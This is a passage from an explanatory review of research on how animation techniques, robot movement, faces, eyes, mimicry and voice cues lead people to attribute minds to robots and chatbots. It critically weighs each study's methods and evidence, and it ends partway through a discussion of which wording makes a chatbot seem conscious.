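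Follow-through is the movement that continues as an action ends. A hand keeps moving after it lets go of a ball, and loose parts such as ears or a tail settle later than the body. The next action should also begin before the last one is over. Lasseter quotes Walt Disney's description of a man going to bed, who reaches for the door before he gets to it and undoes his tie as he walks away. If he stopped between actions, he would seem to be thinking of each one separately instead of carrying out a single intention.

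Timing can change the meaning of a movement even when the poses stay the same. Thomas and Johnston imagined two drawings of a head, one leaning towards the right shoulder and one towards the left, and varied the number of drawings between them. With no drawings in between, something has hit the character with tremendous force. With four, the character is giving a crisp order, and with nine it is thinking something over. The slowest of these movements takes less than a second on screen.

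Audiences learn what an outcome meant to a character from its visible reaction. The small lamp in *Luxo Jr.* chases a ball in quick hops with its head up, then hops away slowly with its head down after bursting it. Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film likewise attributed feelings to the shapes once they knew what the shapes had won or lost.

All four techniques make a character's movements look like the result of thought. The later SIGGRAPH notes *Tricks to Animating Characters with a Computer* warn that if a character's actions seem unrelated, the audience will notice that the animator is moving the character. This is close to Heider and Simmel's idea that viewers look for the origin of each movement. The animator has to make that origin appear to be inside the character.

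The computer scientist Joseph Bates recommended these ideas to AI researchers in *The role of emotion in believable agents* (1994). He quotes Thomas and Johnston's claim that Disney's methods produce drawings that "appear to think and make decisions and act of their own volition". A "believable" character, in this sense, gives an illusion of life that lets the audience suspend disbelief, as Bugs Bunny does. It doesn't have to be honest or realistic. Bates argued that artificial characters would need clearly expressed, well-timed emotion to create that illusion.

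Suspending disbelief is different from believing. People watching *Luxo Jr.* can feel sorry for the lamp while knowing that it is a computer drawing.

Animators learned these techniques by trial and error in front of audiences rather than from experiments. Fifty years of successful films is good evidence that the techniques work in combination, but weaker evidence for any one of them, because a film uses them all at once, along with a story and music. Animators also judged success by whether the audience was entertained, and a character can be entertaining for many reasons.

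### Testing forethought and reaction

Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011), in *Expressing Thought*, tested two of these techniques separately. Doug Dooley, an animator at Pixar, animated a model of a real robot, the PR2, as it tried to open a door, deliver a drink, usher someone into a room and ask for help plugging itself in. In some versions the robot showed forethought, for example by looking around the door handle and scratching its head before it acted. In some versions it reacted to the outcome, rolling away briskly after a success or slumping off slowly after a failure. Each of the 273 online viewers saw one combination, with forethought and reaction each either present or absent, in two successes and two failures.

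Forethought made viewers surer that they knew what the robot was trying to do (5.69 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.20 without it), but they did not describe its aim more accurately. Lasseter's claim that anticipation leaves no doubt about the next action may therefore be true only of viewers' confidence. However, the test of accuracy was crude, because Takayama and colleagues counted a description as correct if it contained either of two expected verbs. For the door scene, 84% of descriptions were correct, probably because there is little else a robot facing a door could be trying to do. Only 29% were correct for the ushering scene, where viewers had to write "direct" or "greet".

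The robot also seemed more appealing and approachable when it showed forethought, but not reliably more intelligent or competent. Reacting did raise its "smartness" score, which combined the intelligence and competence ratings, to 4.72, compared with 3.86 for a robot that did not react. Succeeding at the task made about the same difference (4.74 for success and 3.86 for failure). Viewers may have reasoned that a robot that looks disappointed must have noticed that it failed.

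Noticing a failure implies having a goal, so this result suggests that viewers may have seen the robot as an agent. But the researchers asked about intelligence and competence, not about whether the robot had goals or feelings. They also asked every viewer what the robot was "trying to do", which assumes it had a goal.

*Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018) reviewed 27 articles and found that the techniques generally improve people's impressions of a robot and their understanding of its intentions. They also help people relate to robots that don't look human. The review called for longer tests, since a charming movement may become tiresome with repetition.

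### Apple's expressive lamp

Researchers at Apple have since built a robot inspired by *Luxo Jr.*, with a lamp for a head on a jointed arm. Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEGNT*, describe the choice between plain and expressive movement with a formula. The robot should choose the movements that maximise

F + γE

where F measures how well the movements achieve the task, E measures how well they express intention, attention, attitude or emotion, and γ is the weight given to expression. If γ is 0, the lamp goes straight to its goal. If γ is larger, a detour such as a glance at the user can be worth the time it takes. The formula describes the idea and did not generate the movements, which animators and robotics researchers designed by hand.

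When a user asked the lamp to move somewhere out of reach, the plain version moved as far as it could and then reported the problem. The expressive version paused, stretched as if straining, looked back at the user and shook its head before it spoke.

Twenty-one people, recruited within the company, watched videos of the expressive and plain versions of the lamp in six tasks and rated each video on six questions from 0 to 100. The expressive version averaged 56.16 and the plain one 28.77. The statistical evidence of a difference was strongest for perceived character and emotion, followed by human-likeness, and weakest for intelligence. Expressive movement may therefore affect a machine's apparent personality more than its apparent intelligence.

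Hu and colleagues report a very large test statistic for the overall difference (t = 19.85), but it is about what they would get by treating all 756 ratings of each version (21 × 6 × 6) as independent. Ratings from the same person tend to be alike, so the 27-point gap, though still large, is less certain than it would be with 756 independent ratings.

Part of the gap may come from movement of any kind. In the music task, the expressive lamp danced while the plain one stayed still, and in the conversation task the plain lamp only talked. The expressive lamp scored reliably higher on every question in these two tasks and in a third, in which the lamp reminded someone to drink water. In the three practical tasks, where both lamps had to move, they did not differ reliably on questions such as how intelligent the lamp seemed. Adding a lamp that danced just as much but out of time with the music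 would have shown whether the expression mattered.

The comments are more informative about whether viewers saw a mind in the lamp. Viewers compared the expressive version to a puppy or a child, and one said it looked as if it was having fun. Another thought it leaned towards the user's work out of interest and seemed happy to help. Viewers called the plain version a tool, but one wrote that it "seemed to struggle" when it stretched towards a note it couldn't reach, although nobody had designed that movement to express anything.

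Some viewers disliked the same movements. One thought the lamp's attempt to gather momentum looked fake, and another objected to its "looking" at notes because they thought it had no camera in its head. A third thought its constant movement during conversation meant it wasn't paying attention. People with a background in robotics or expressive design, such as animation, gave lower ratings overall, though they too preferred the expressive version.

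### How human a face has to look

A still face can also suggest a mind. In face-morphing studies, researchers blend a human face with a doll's or statue's in different proportions and ask viewers how much of a mind each blend has. They can then estimate the proportion of human face at which viewers reliably start to see a mind.

Looser and Wheatley found in 2010 that viewers saw a mind in a face only past a fairly sharp boundary, closer to the human end of the range than the doll end, according to an article for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. This suggests that people don't judge minds simply by resemblance, which would make the ratings climb steadily and put the threshold near the middle. Making a doll's face slightly more realistic may therefore not make it seem to have a mind until it crosses that boundary.

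The boundary can depend on which group a face is said to come from. In 2014, Hackel, Looser and Van Bavel assigned people to groups created for the experiment and told them that the blends were based on models from their own group or the other one. The threshold was 63% human for faces from their own group and 67% for the others. In a second experiment, New York University students judged faces described as coming from their own university or from Boston University. Only students who identified strongly with their own university set a higher threshold for faces from the other. In a third, Democrats and Republicans who felt threatened by the other party set a lower threshold for its members, perhaps because it is useful to know what an opponent is thinking.

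People's beliefs about a face changed how human it had to look before they saw a mind in it. The shift was only four percentage points, but the faces themselves did not explain it. A user who thinks of a chatbot as an ally or a threat might similarly see a mind in a less human face, though these experiments did not involve chatbots and used still images meant to look like real faces. Lasseter's lamps have no faces and seem to have minds because of how they move, so not every character has to reach this threshold.

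### Adding and removing eyes

*The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Hietanen, Linnunsalo and Küster. The researchers generated realistic pictures of humanoid robots with eyes, then made a second version of each with the eyes digitally removed. Two hundred people each rated 24 pictures from 1 to 9 on questions such as whether the robot could control itself or feel fear. Robots with eyes got higher ratings for both agency and experience, and the difference was larger for robots with childlike proportions.

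This experiment is unusually direct, because the researchers changed only one feature of the picture and asked about mental capacities. But a face designed to have eyes looks incomplete without them, so the eyeless robots' low ratings may partly reflect the impression that something was wrong. Comparing robots designed with eyes to robots designed without them would help, though such robots would differ in other ways too.

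In the second experiment, 100 other people sorted pictures and words by pressing keys as fast as they could. People tend to respond faster when two things they associate share a key, and these participants responded faster when robots with eyes shared a key with words suggesting agency, such as "planful", or experience, such as "emotional". Linnunsalo told Dolan that the agreement between the two experiments suggests the effect is robust and deeply rooted in how people think about others.

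The speed of these responses makes it less likely that people were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the contrasting words included "mindless" and "unfeeling", which are also unpleasant. If people find eyeless faces unpleasant, they could associate them with those words without judging whether the faces have minds. The halo effect raised the same problem for walking speed.

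The experiments used only still pictures of robots, so they can't show what eyes add when they move. Gaze may matter more than the eyes themselves. Apple's lamp has no realistic eyes, but when it turned its head back towards someone giving it instructions, several viewers thought it was paying attention, and one imagined it asking "is this good?"

### A counsellor that mirrors the user

People in conversation often copy each other's expressions and posture without noticing, which psychologists call mimicry. When a chatbot's character mimics a user, its expressive movements are also contingent, meaning that they respond to what the user does. In a 2005 virtual reality experiment, people rated a character more positively and found it more persuasive when it subtly copied their head movements. Later results have been less consistent.

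In *Listening and Mirroring*, Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested mimicry alongside attentive language. Twenty people in virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a seated male counsellor about moderately personal questions. GPT-4o mini wrote the counsellor's replies. In two conversations, it was instructed to acknowledge feelings and refer back to what the person had said. In the other two, it was professional and neutral. The counsellor mirrored the participant in one conversation of each kind.

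The headset tracked the participant's face and position. If the participant smiled or frowned steadily for 30 frames, the counsellor did the same. If the participant's head tilted by more than 10 degrees, the counsellor's head tilted to match, up to 30 degrees. The counsellor also slouched when the participant did. In testing, these responses began about two to four seconds after the participant's movement.

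| Average score | Neutral language, no mimicry | Neutral language, mimicry | Attentive language, no mimicry | Attentive language, mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 42.00 | 46.75 | 50.90 | 51.70 |
| Humanness | 6.95 | 8.40 | 7.60 | 8.85 |
| Eeriness | 7.55 | 7.00 | 6.95 | 7.20 |

Attentive language raised the average empathy score from about 44.4 to 51.3 (p = 0.013). Mimicry raised it by less than half as much, and this increase was not reliable (p = 0.27). Mimicry raised the humanness score from about 7.3 to 8.6, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), while attentive language had no reliable effect on it. Neither affected eeriness.

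The humanness scores appear to be the sum of three ratings from 1 to 7, so the possible range is 3 to 21. Even with mimicry, the counsellor scored well below the midpoint of 12. The ratings covered how synthetic or real it seemed, how mechanical its movements were and how humanlike it was. A character could score higher on all three by moving more smoothly, without seeming to think or feel anything.

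Twenty people are too few to settle whether mimicry matters. If its true effect on humanness is as large as the one observed, an experiment of this size would find a significant result only about half the time, and an 80% chance would require about 40 people. The data are also quite compatible with no effect. The finding about language is stronger but still uncertain, because it narrowly misses the significance threshold of 0.0125 that applies after correcting for four outcome measures. Gomez and colleagues add that they did not match the length of the replies, so participants may have responded partly to how much the counsellor said.

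The counsellor could also copy only what people did, and some people hardly smiled, tilted or slouched. Among women, those who received more mimicry rated the counsellor as more empathetic and more human. But this result comes from eight women with two conversations each, and the analysis treated the 16 conversations as if from 16 people. A simpler explanation than mimicry is that women who enjoyed the conversation smiled more, which made the counsellor smile more, and also gave it higher ratings.

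Participants' comments suggest that the same kind of movement can help or hurt depending on how well it is done. One person said the counsellor's posture made it seem ready to listen. Another found its first head movement "a bit eerie" and contrived. Several complained that the counsellor interrupted them while they were thinking, and a sympathetic posture probably can't make up for that.

### The uncanny valley

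Lifelike faces can also repel people. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, but find them eerie when they look almost human. He called this drop in liking the "uncanny valley". If he was right, a more realistic face could make a chatbot less effective as a companion.

In *Examining the Effects of Human-Likeness of Avatars on Emotion Perception*, Zhang, Faruk and colleagues (2025) transferred actors' facial expressions to animated characters, including a human, a raccoon, a shark and a banana, and asked viewers what emotion each clip made them feel. The human character produced more negative feelings, while the raccoon and shark produced more positive ones.

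This evidence is thin. Only four people took part in the first study and 11 in the second, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that cuteness may explain some of the results. The clips showed anger, disgust, fear and sadness as well as happiness and surprise. If viewers felt worse after watching an angry human than an angry banana, it could be because the human looked convincingly angry.

It is also unclear whether eeriness leads people to see more or less of a mind. A face might seem eerie because it looks dead, in which case viewers would see less of a mind in it, or because something appears to be looking out of it. One viewer of Apple's lamp found the plain version "kinda creepy as if it was intently staring" during a conversation. That lamp had no face and barely moved, so realism can't have been the problem, and the viewer was describing attention that the designers hadn't built in.

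The complaints about the lamp and the counsellor suggest that mismatch is another source of discomfort. People objected when a movement did not suit the machine's apparent abilities, or when lively gestures came with a stiff, automated voice. If so, a designer can avoid eeriness at any level of realism by making the parts of a character consistent with one another. Lasseter gave similar advice about exaggeration, which looks wrong if it affects only one element of an otherwise lifelike scene.

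### Animated characters in current chatbots

Companies already sell animated chatbot characters. Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, note that xAI added 3D animated companions to its Grok chatbot app for paying subscribers in July 2025. In January 2026, the gaming company Razer announced a companion that appears as a 5.5-inch hologram on the user's desk. Earlier research on people's attachment to companion chatbots such as Replika did not separate the effect of a visible body from the effects of the product's other features.

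Hamada and Gu built a tool called Deskmate to make that separation possible. It adds an animated character to an ordinary voice chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Grok, without changing how the chatbot works. Researchers can randomly assign people to see no character, a motionless one or one whose mouth moves with the voice. So far Hamada and Gu have described the tool but not tested its effect on users.

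Deskmate sets the character's mouth shapes and expressions from simple properties of the sound, such as loudness and sudden peaks, without recognising any words. A character animated this way could look equally lively while reading out a joke and a diagnosis. By the animators' standard, its movements don't result from thought, but users may still connect them with the words they hear, as one participant did with nods that were triggered by a timer.

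Even in a well-run experiment with this tool, people who see a friendly face may talk to the chatbot more warmly, and the chatbot may then reply more warmly. If they attribute more feeling to it, the cause could be the face, the warmer replies or both. Hamada and Gu suggest isolating the effect of the face by playing everyone the same recorded speech. But a recording can't respond to what the listener says, so the experiment would leave out the responsiveness that makes a chatbot a conversation partner.

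## Voice: intonation, pauses and hesitation

Many chatbots without a face can speak. Speech adds paralinguistic cues such as pitch, loudness, pace and pauses. These cues can change what a sentence means, so "that's fine" can sound sincere, resigned or furious. They may also affect how much of a mind the speaker seems to have, whatever the words are.

### Why a voice might suggest thought

Speakers usually compose sentences while saying them, whereas writers can finish a message before anyone reads it. Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017) argue in *The Humanizing Voice* that speech therefore gives listeners evidence of mental activity as it happens. A rising pitch may convey enthusiasm, and a pause may convey careful reasoning. They compare this to movement, since varied pitch and pace may make a mind seem active much as varied movement makes a body look alive. On this view, a monotone would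 make a mind seem less active, as constant speed makes a dot drifting across a screen look less alive.

Earlier research showed that people judge what someone is thinking or feeling more accurately from speech than from text. Schroeder and colleagues claim that speech also makes a person seem more capable of thinking and feeling. In experiments they cite, people who heard job candidates' pitches thought the candidates were more intelligent, thoughtful and rational than people who read the same words. Seeing the candidates as well as hearing them did not improve these impressions further.

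A synthetic voice can rise and pause in the same places as a human speaker's without the same cause. A text-to-speech program, for example, starts from finished text, so its pauses don't come from searching for a word.

### Who wrote the script

In *Mistaking Minds and Machines*, Schroeder and Epley (2016) ran four experiments in which people judged whether a human or a computer had created a piece of text. Some people read the text and others heard an actor read it aloud. Those who heard it were more likely to say a human had created it, whether the real author was a human or a computer.

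In the first two experiments, some participants watched a subtitled video of a person performing the script, without hearing the voice. Seeing a person did not make them more likely than readers to say that a human had written it, which suggests that a voice does more than remind people that a human was involved. In the fourth experiment, Schroeder and Epley compared natural speech with speech that lacked its usual variation in pace and intonation. The flat speech had no advantage over text, so a voice was not enough by itself.

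These experiments show that an expressive voice can lead people to mistake a machine's words for a person's. That is different from seeing a mind in something they know is a machine, and the two are easy to confuse because the first can look like the second in the data. Suppose a listener thinks there is a probability *p* that the speaker is human, and would rate a human's mind at *H* and a machine's at *C*. The listener's average rating should then be about

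*p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose listeners rate a human's agency at 94 out of 100 and a machine's at 30, which are close to the ratings that Ladak and colleagues found for an adult human and for various AI systems. If a voice raises the chance that listeners take the speaker for a human from 0.4 to 0.6, the average rating rises from about 56 to 68, although listeners think no more highly of machines than before. Someone who has opened a chatbot app and knows the speaker is a machine will give a higher rating only if the voice makes them rate machines more highly. Schroeder and Epley's question about authorship does not measure that change.

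### Hearing people explain their opinions

The 2017 experiments measured how capable a speaker seemed, but all the speakers were people. In the first, six people explained on camera their strong opinions about abortion, the war in Afghanistan or country and rap music. Other people then watched one of the videos, listened to its soundtrack or read a transcript with most of the "um"s removed. The speakers in the second and third experiments supported candidates in the 2016 US presidential primaries and general election. The fourth reused the speeches about the primaries.

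Raters compared each speaker with the average person on a scale from −3 to 3. Six of the 12 items were about thinking, such as being rational and having self-restraint, and the other six were about feeling, such as being warm and not being "mechanical and cold, like a robot". The table shows how much higher the average rating was among people who heard the speaker than among people who read the transcript. There were 2,386 raters in all, but the table leaves out ratings from those who watched videos, read statements that the speakers had typed themselves or heard a synthetic voice.

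| Topic | Thinking, rater disagreed | Feeling, rater disagreed | Thinking, rater agreed | Feeling, rater agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, war or music | +0.57 | +0.44 | +0.28 | −0.19 |
| Primaries | +0.54 | +0.12 | +0.21 | +0.05 |
| General election | +0.38 | +0.13 | +0.68 | +0.32 |
| Primaries, second test | +0.38 | −0.04 | +0.17 | −0.38 |

Schroeder and colleagues expected a voice to matter most when people disagreed with the speaker, because people tend to assume that those who agree with them also think as they do. Voice reliably raised ratings for thinking in all four experiments when raters disagreed. When they agreed, voice made no reliable difference in the first experiment, raised ratings for thinking in the second and raised both kinds of rating in the third.

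A voice may also help when people agree. All four differences for thinking were positive among raters who agreed, too, and there were fewer of these raters, so a real effect was harder to detect. Only the first experiment found that the effect of voice differed reliably between people who agreed and people who disagreed.

The weaker effect on feeling was more consistent, and the researchers had not predicted it. They suggest that a voice may convey thinking more clearly than feeling, or that the result came from the task, in which speakers explained opinions rather than describing emotional experiences. Speakers describing a bereavement might produce a different pattern. If the weaker effect on feeling also holds for chatbots, adding a voice would raise their agency ratings, which are already middling, more than their experience ratings, which are low.

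Some of the effect could also be a halo effect, as with walking speed. Schroeder and colleagues point out that people also consider faults such as jealousy and impatience distinctively human, but the scale they used contains few such faults.

### What happens when the voice is flat

In the fourth experiment, the researchers also ran the transcripts through a text-to-speech program, using its "Alice" and "George" voices. They told listeners that someone had read the speaker's words aloud, so the listeners were still rating a human being and only the delivery had changed.

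Among people who disagreed with the speaker, ratings for thinking averaged 0.66 with the natural voice, 0.49 with the synthetic voice and 0.28 with the transcript. The synthetic voice's rating did not differ reliably from either of the others. For feeling, the synthetic voice averaged −0.04, reliably below both the natural voice (0.37) and the transcript (0.41). The flat synthetic voice evidently made speakers seem colder than no voice did. Perhaps readers imagine a suitable tone, and a synthetic voice prevents this by supplying the wrong one.

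The researchers then measured the recordings to find out which features predicted listeners' ratings. The natural voices varied in pitch about twice as much as the synthetic ones, with standard deviations of 51 and 23 hertz, and contained more pauses. Listeners saw more humanlike qualities in voices with more varied pitch and more pauses. A voice's average pitch and the length of the speech did not reliably predict the ratings.

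Intonation has better support than pauses as an explanation for the natural voice's advantage. The researchers reported that pauses took up 61% of the natural speech, but they counted every hundredth of a second in which their software found no pitch, including consonants such as "s" and "f", which have none. The two features were also so closely correlated that the researchers could not separate their effects. When they took intonation into account, the estimated advantage of the natural voice shrank from 0.33 points to 0.23. When they took pauses into account instead, it rose slightly to 0.36, though it became too uncertain to count as reliable. A further statistical test favoured both features as explanations, but the support for pauses is weak because accounting for them did not reduce the estimated advantage.

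These findings depend on eight speakers and two synthetic voices from a free website in 2016. Synthetic speech has improved a lot since then, so the result for "Alice" and "George" is evidence against flat delivery rather than against synthetic voices in general.

### How close current voices are

*Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine voice systems available in 2025, including those of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Twenty-eight volunteers recorded conversations with them, most lasting 20 to 60 seconds. The researchers often gave the system a human role, such as the volunteer's mother asking about exam results, and told it not to reveal that it was a machine. They also evened out the silences between turns, so slow replies could not give a system away. Nearly 400 people then listened to these recordings and to conversations between two humans, and judged whether the second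 speaker was a human or a machine.

Listeners took the systems for human in 7% to 31% of trials, depending on the system. They correctly recognised human speakers 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Listeners most familiar with AI answered correctly 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. An effect that depends on mistaking a system for a human may therefore weaken as people get used to these voices.

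To find out what had revealed the systems as machines, the researchers had people rate the conversations on 18 qualities. The systems came close to humans in logic, pronunciation and remembering what the other speaker had said. They did worse at varying rhythm and pitch and at stressing the right words, and they rarely said "um" or made breathing sounds. Raters who suspected they were hearing a machine may have marked its intonation down for that reason. Still, these weaknesses closely match the features that Schroeder and Epley removed from natural speech.

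The sound of the voice was only part of the problem. Li and colleagues also had text-to-speech models read scripted conversations, which passed as human more often than most of the nine systems but less often than real people. A system in a live conversation has to decide both what to say and how to say it, and it can sound natural but still use a cheerful tone for bad news. Newer systems may do better. OpenAI released GPT-Live, a full-duplex system, in July 2026 (Hamada and Gu), well after this test.

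### Fillers and breaths as signs of a person

Listeners in another experiment could hardly tell synthetic voices from human ones. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people 16 clips of simulated scam calls, each 10 to 15 seconds long. Eight clips had synthetic voices and eight had human ones. The most common answer was "human" for six of the synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the human ones.

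Participants answered 37.5% of the questions correctly. Bhatti and colleagues counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so 50% is not a fair standard for this score, although they call it worse than guessing. Their separate measure of how well people could distinguish the two kinds of voice was about zero, which supports the simpler conclusion that people could not tell them apart. The clips were much shorter than a conversation and did not require a system to respond to anyone.

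Listeners gave similar reasons whether they were right or wrong. They took fillers, pauses, repetitions, stumbles and breaths as signs of a human, even when the voice was synthetic. One wrote that the speaker "faltered in the speech at least once". Listeners were suspicious of voices that sounded too smooth or crisp, and they often judged flat human voices to be AI. But only two people recorded the human clips, so one unexpressive speaker could account for several of these mistakes.

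The reasons people gave may not be what decided their answers. The human and synthetic versions of each script contained the same "uh"s and "um"s, so a listener who called one version human because of an "um" could have heard it in the other version too. People may have formed an overall impression and then mentioned whichever detail supported it, just as one participant in the experiment with the nodding avatar remembered the nods that came at emotional moments. Researchers have to add a filler to some recordings and leave it out of otherwise identical ones to find out what effect it has.

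An audible breath suggests lungs, so it is an animacy cue in the strict sense, but it is weak evidence of thought, since a sleeping dog breathes audibly too. A filler such as "um" is closer to a sign of thought because it suggests that someone is choosing words. A listener trying to decide whether a caller is human can use either cue, since humans have both bodies and thoughts. Someone who knows the speaker is software might merely find the breath odd. None of these experiments varied breathing on its own.

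### "Um" from a known machine

Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, varied hesitation alone. In an online game, 56 people in Ireland each took turns with a partner, introduced as a speech agent, to describe objects on a grid for the other to find. The agent began its descriptions with "uh, um" for 26 participants and spoke fluently for the other 30. Both versions used recordings of the same kind of synthetic Irish male voice.

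Players rated the agent before and after the game. Their ratings of its competence and dependability fell if it spoke fluently, but stayed about the same if it hesitated. Hesitation made no reliable difference to how humanlike it seemed. This is surprising, because one might expect "um" to make a machine sound more human and less capable. In human conversation, hesitation can warn a listener that something hard to name is coming, so the "um" may have helped players prepare for the description, whatever they thought had produced it.

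The game also measured whether players allowed for what the agent could see. This comes closer to mind attribution than the ratings do, because it involves treating the agent as having a view of its own. Sometimes the player had to describe a small bone while a larger one was also on the grid. If the agent could see the larger bone too, the player needed to say "the small bone". If only the player could see it, "the bone" was enough, and a player who considered the agent's view would have left out "small".

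Players said "small" almost as often when the larger object was hidden from the agent as when it was not. Jacka and colleagues had expected hesitation to make people pay more attention to the agent's point of view, but they found no clear effect, and the difference they did find was in the opposite direction. The result doesn't support the idea that adding "um" makes people treat a machine as more of a mind. It also doesn't show that players saw the agent as mindless, because the estimates were very uncertain and people don't always take another person's view into account either.

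### Voice when users know it is a chatbot

*Disclosure By Design* (2026) makes the stronger claim that synthetic speech in general gives people a greater sense of personhood than text, even when they know the system is artificial. The paper cites three earlier studies, the latest from 2024, and attributes the effect to listeners automatically processing intonation, accent and emotion as signs of identity and social intent. If that is right, a chatbot's voice may weaken its spoken announcement that it is an AI.

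The more recent evidence in the same paper is less direct. One study found spoken replies more persuasive than the same replies in writing, but people can find a voice persuasive without seeing a mind behind it. Another found more signs of emotional engagement when people spoke with a chatbot than when they typed, though those who choose to speak may already want a more personal conversation.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. The researchers also varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. Using text or either voice made no significant difference to participants' loneliness, how much they socialised with other people, their dependence on the chatbot or their problematic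 use of it.

The trial is evidence against large effects on these outcomes over four weeks, because it was big and participants used a working chatbot rather than rating a clip. But none of the four outcomes measures whether people attribute a mind to the chatbot. Someone could come to feel that a speaking chatbot understands them and still be just as lonely, since loneliness also depends on family, friends, health and work. A voice could also make someone less lonely by filling a quiet flat, as a radio does, without seeming to have a mind. Hamada and Gu likewise argue that researchers should study how humanlike a voice is separately from whether it changes people's perceptions or their lives.

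Of these experiments, only Jacka and colleagues' changed the voice of a speaker that people knew was a machine and asked about something close to mind, and they asked about human-likeness rather than thoughts or feelings. Schroeder and Epley, Li and colleagues, and Bhatti and colleagues asked people to tell humans from machines, and the speakers in the 2017 experiments were human. A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give people the same chatbot answers as text, in a flat voice or in an expressive voice, tell everyone that the answers came from an AI, and ask them to rate its ability to plan and its ability to feel. The 2017 results suggest that the expressive voice would raise the planning rating more than the feeling rating, and that the flat voice might make the chatbot seem colder than text does.

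## Whether words matter more than animacy cues

People attribute some mind to ChatGPT even when it has no voice, face or body. A popular explanation is that humans evolved to detect agents from very little evidence, and that chatbots trigger this tendency. If so, people may respond to a chatbot much as Heider and Simmel's viewers responded to triangles. Alternatively, people may respond mainly to what chatbots write, in which case pauses, nods and voices may matter less than designers expect.

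### The argument from an evolved agent detector

Scholars have long proposed that humans have a "hyperactive" agent detector, usually to explain belief in gods and spirits. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to chatbots in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*. They argue that a few cues lead people to see agents where there are none, and that chatbots supply such cues, which makes it hard not to see a mind in a chatbot. In a blog post on the same argument, *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, Reinecke suggests that the response may even be irresistible.

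The evolutionary reasoning depends on unequal costs. Suppose someone hears a rustle in the grass that could be a lion or the wind. Let *p* be the chance of a lion, *M* the cost of ignoring a lion and *F* the cost of running from the wind. Running is the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If ignoring a lion is 99 times as bad as running needlessly, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Anyone who follows this rule will run from the wind many times for each time they run from a lion.

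But the rule is about what to do, not what to believe. Someone can run while thinking it was probably the wind. It is also unclear what danger a user would face by overlooking a mind in a chatbot. Defenders of the argument can reply that the detector evolved long before chatbots existed, so it would react to them whether or not overlooking a mind is still dangerous.

*The Embodied Hijack* makes a stronger version of the argument. Throughout human evolution, fluent and responsive conversation came only from living bodies that could be hungry, hurt or killed. According to the paper, the brain therefore treats such conversation as near-certain evidence of an agent. Telling people that a chatbot has no mind changes what they say about it, but not how they respond while using it. This version has less to do with rustling grass because it makes language a main cue.

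### How well the argument holds up

People sometimes detect agents too readily. Reinecke and colleagues describe an experiment in which people looked at images of pure noise after hearing that the images might contain letters or faces, and reported seeing them more than a third of the time. In another, people walked through a virtual forest looking for other beings, though there were none. The researchers told some that the chance of meeting one was 5%, and others that it was 95%. Mist increased the number of false alarms, but people's expectations had a larger effect.

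The forest experiment is better evidence that expectation affects what people report than that people detect agents automatically, because someone told that they are 95% likely to meet an agent has good reason to report a dim shape as one. People also miss agents, as viewers of the chasing discs did when the "wolf" approached its target indirectly.

A text chatbot has almost none of the motion that makes shapes look alive, but it responds to what the user says. Reinecke and colleagues argue that conversation is an especially strong cue. They cite research suggesting that infants rely on it more than on self-started motion or resemblance to familiar agents. However, infants also followed an unresponsive object that had a face, and the responsive objects only beeped, so these results don't show what words add.

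A rustle is also brief and ambiguous, so a listener has to guess what caused it. A chatbot's user can read hundreds of words, ask questions and look up how the program works, and some of that evidence will suggest that the chatbot is a machine.

When asked, people rate ChatGPT's capacity to feel about as low as a rock's, which fits poorly with the claim that they can't resist seeing a mind in chatbots. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, also notes that people still attribute much less sentience to AI systems than to living things. Social responses to machines may also fade. In the 1990s, researchers found that people were polite to desktop computers and applied other social rules to them. Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, cite researchers who failed to replicate this in 2023 and concluded that the theory "no longer applies to desktop computers".

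However, these ratings measure deliberate beliefs, while the argument is about automatic impressions. People may find it hard to resist the impression that a chatbot has a mind but easy to reject the belief that it does, and a questionnaire can't easily separate the two. Banks and Li (2026), in *Lexical Indicators of Mind Perception in Human-AI Companionship*, attribute some of the gaps in knowledge about companion chatbots to a reliance on self-reports.

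### Which words make a chatbot seem conscious

The most detailed evidence about wording comes from Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*. They took 99 passages from 39 conversations with Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus. Three researchers rated each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features: self-reflection, logical reasoning, empathy, expression of emotion, knowledge, fluency, unexpectedness and a distinct point of view. Then 123 South Korean adults, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious it seemed in each one.

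Kang and colleagues analysed each person's ratings separately to see which features predicted them. The eight features together predicted ratings better than chance for 82 of the 123 respondents. Among those 82, self-reflection was the most common positive influence, with a reliable effect for 39 people, followed by emotional expression for 35. Displays of knowledge were the most common negative influence, also for 39. A chatbot therefore seems more conscious to many readers when it writes about its own inner states, and less conscious when it recites facts.

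Each of these features mattered reliably for fewer than half of the 82, and for about three in ten of all respondents. The researchers sorted the 82 into seven groups with different patterns. Fluency lowered ratings in one group and raised them in another. This counts against any theory that fluent language automatically suggests a mind, but all the passages came from a fluent model, so the study could not show what happens when fluency is missing.

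The researchers did not vary one feature at a time, and features can occur together. A passage in which the model reflects on itself may also express emotion and contain few facts. To check for overlap, they calculated each feature's variance inflation factor, which is

1 / (1 − *R*²)

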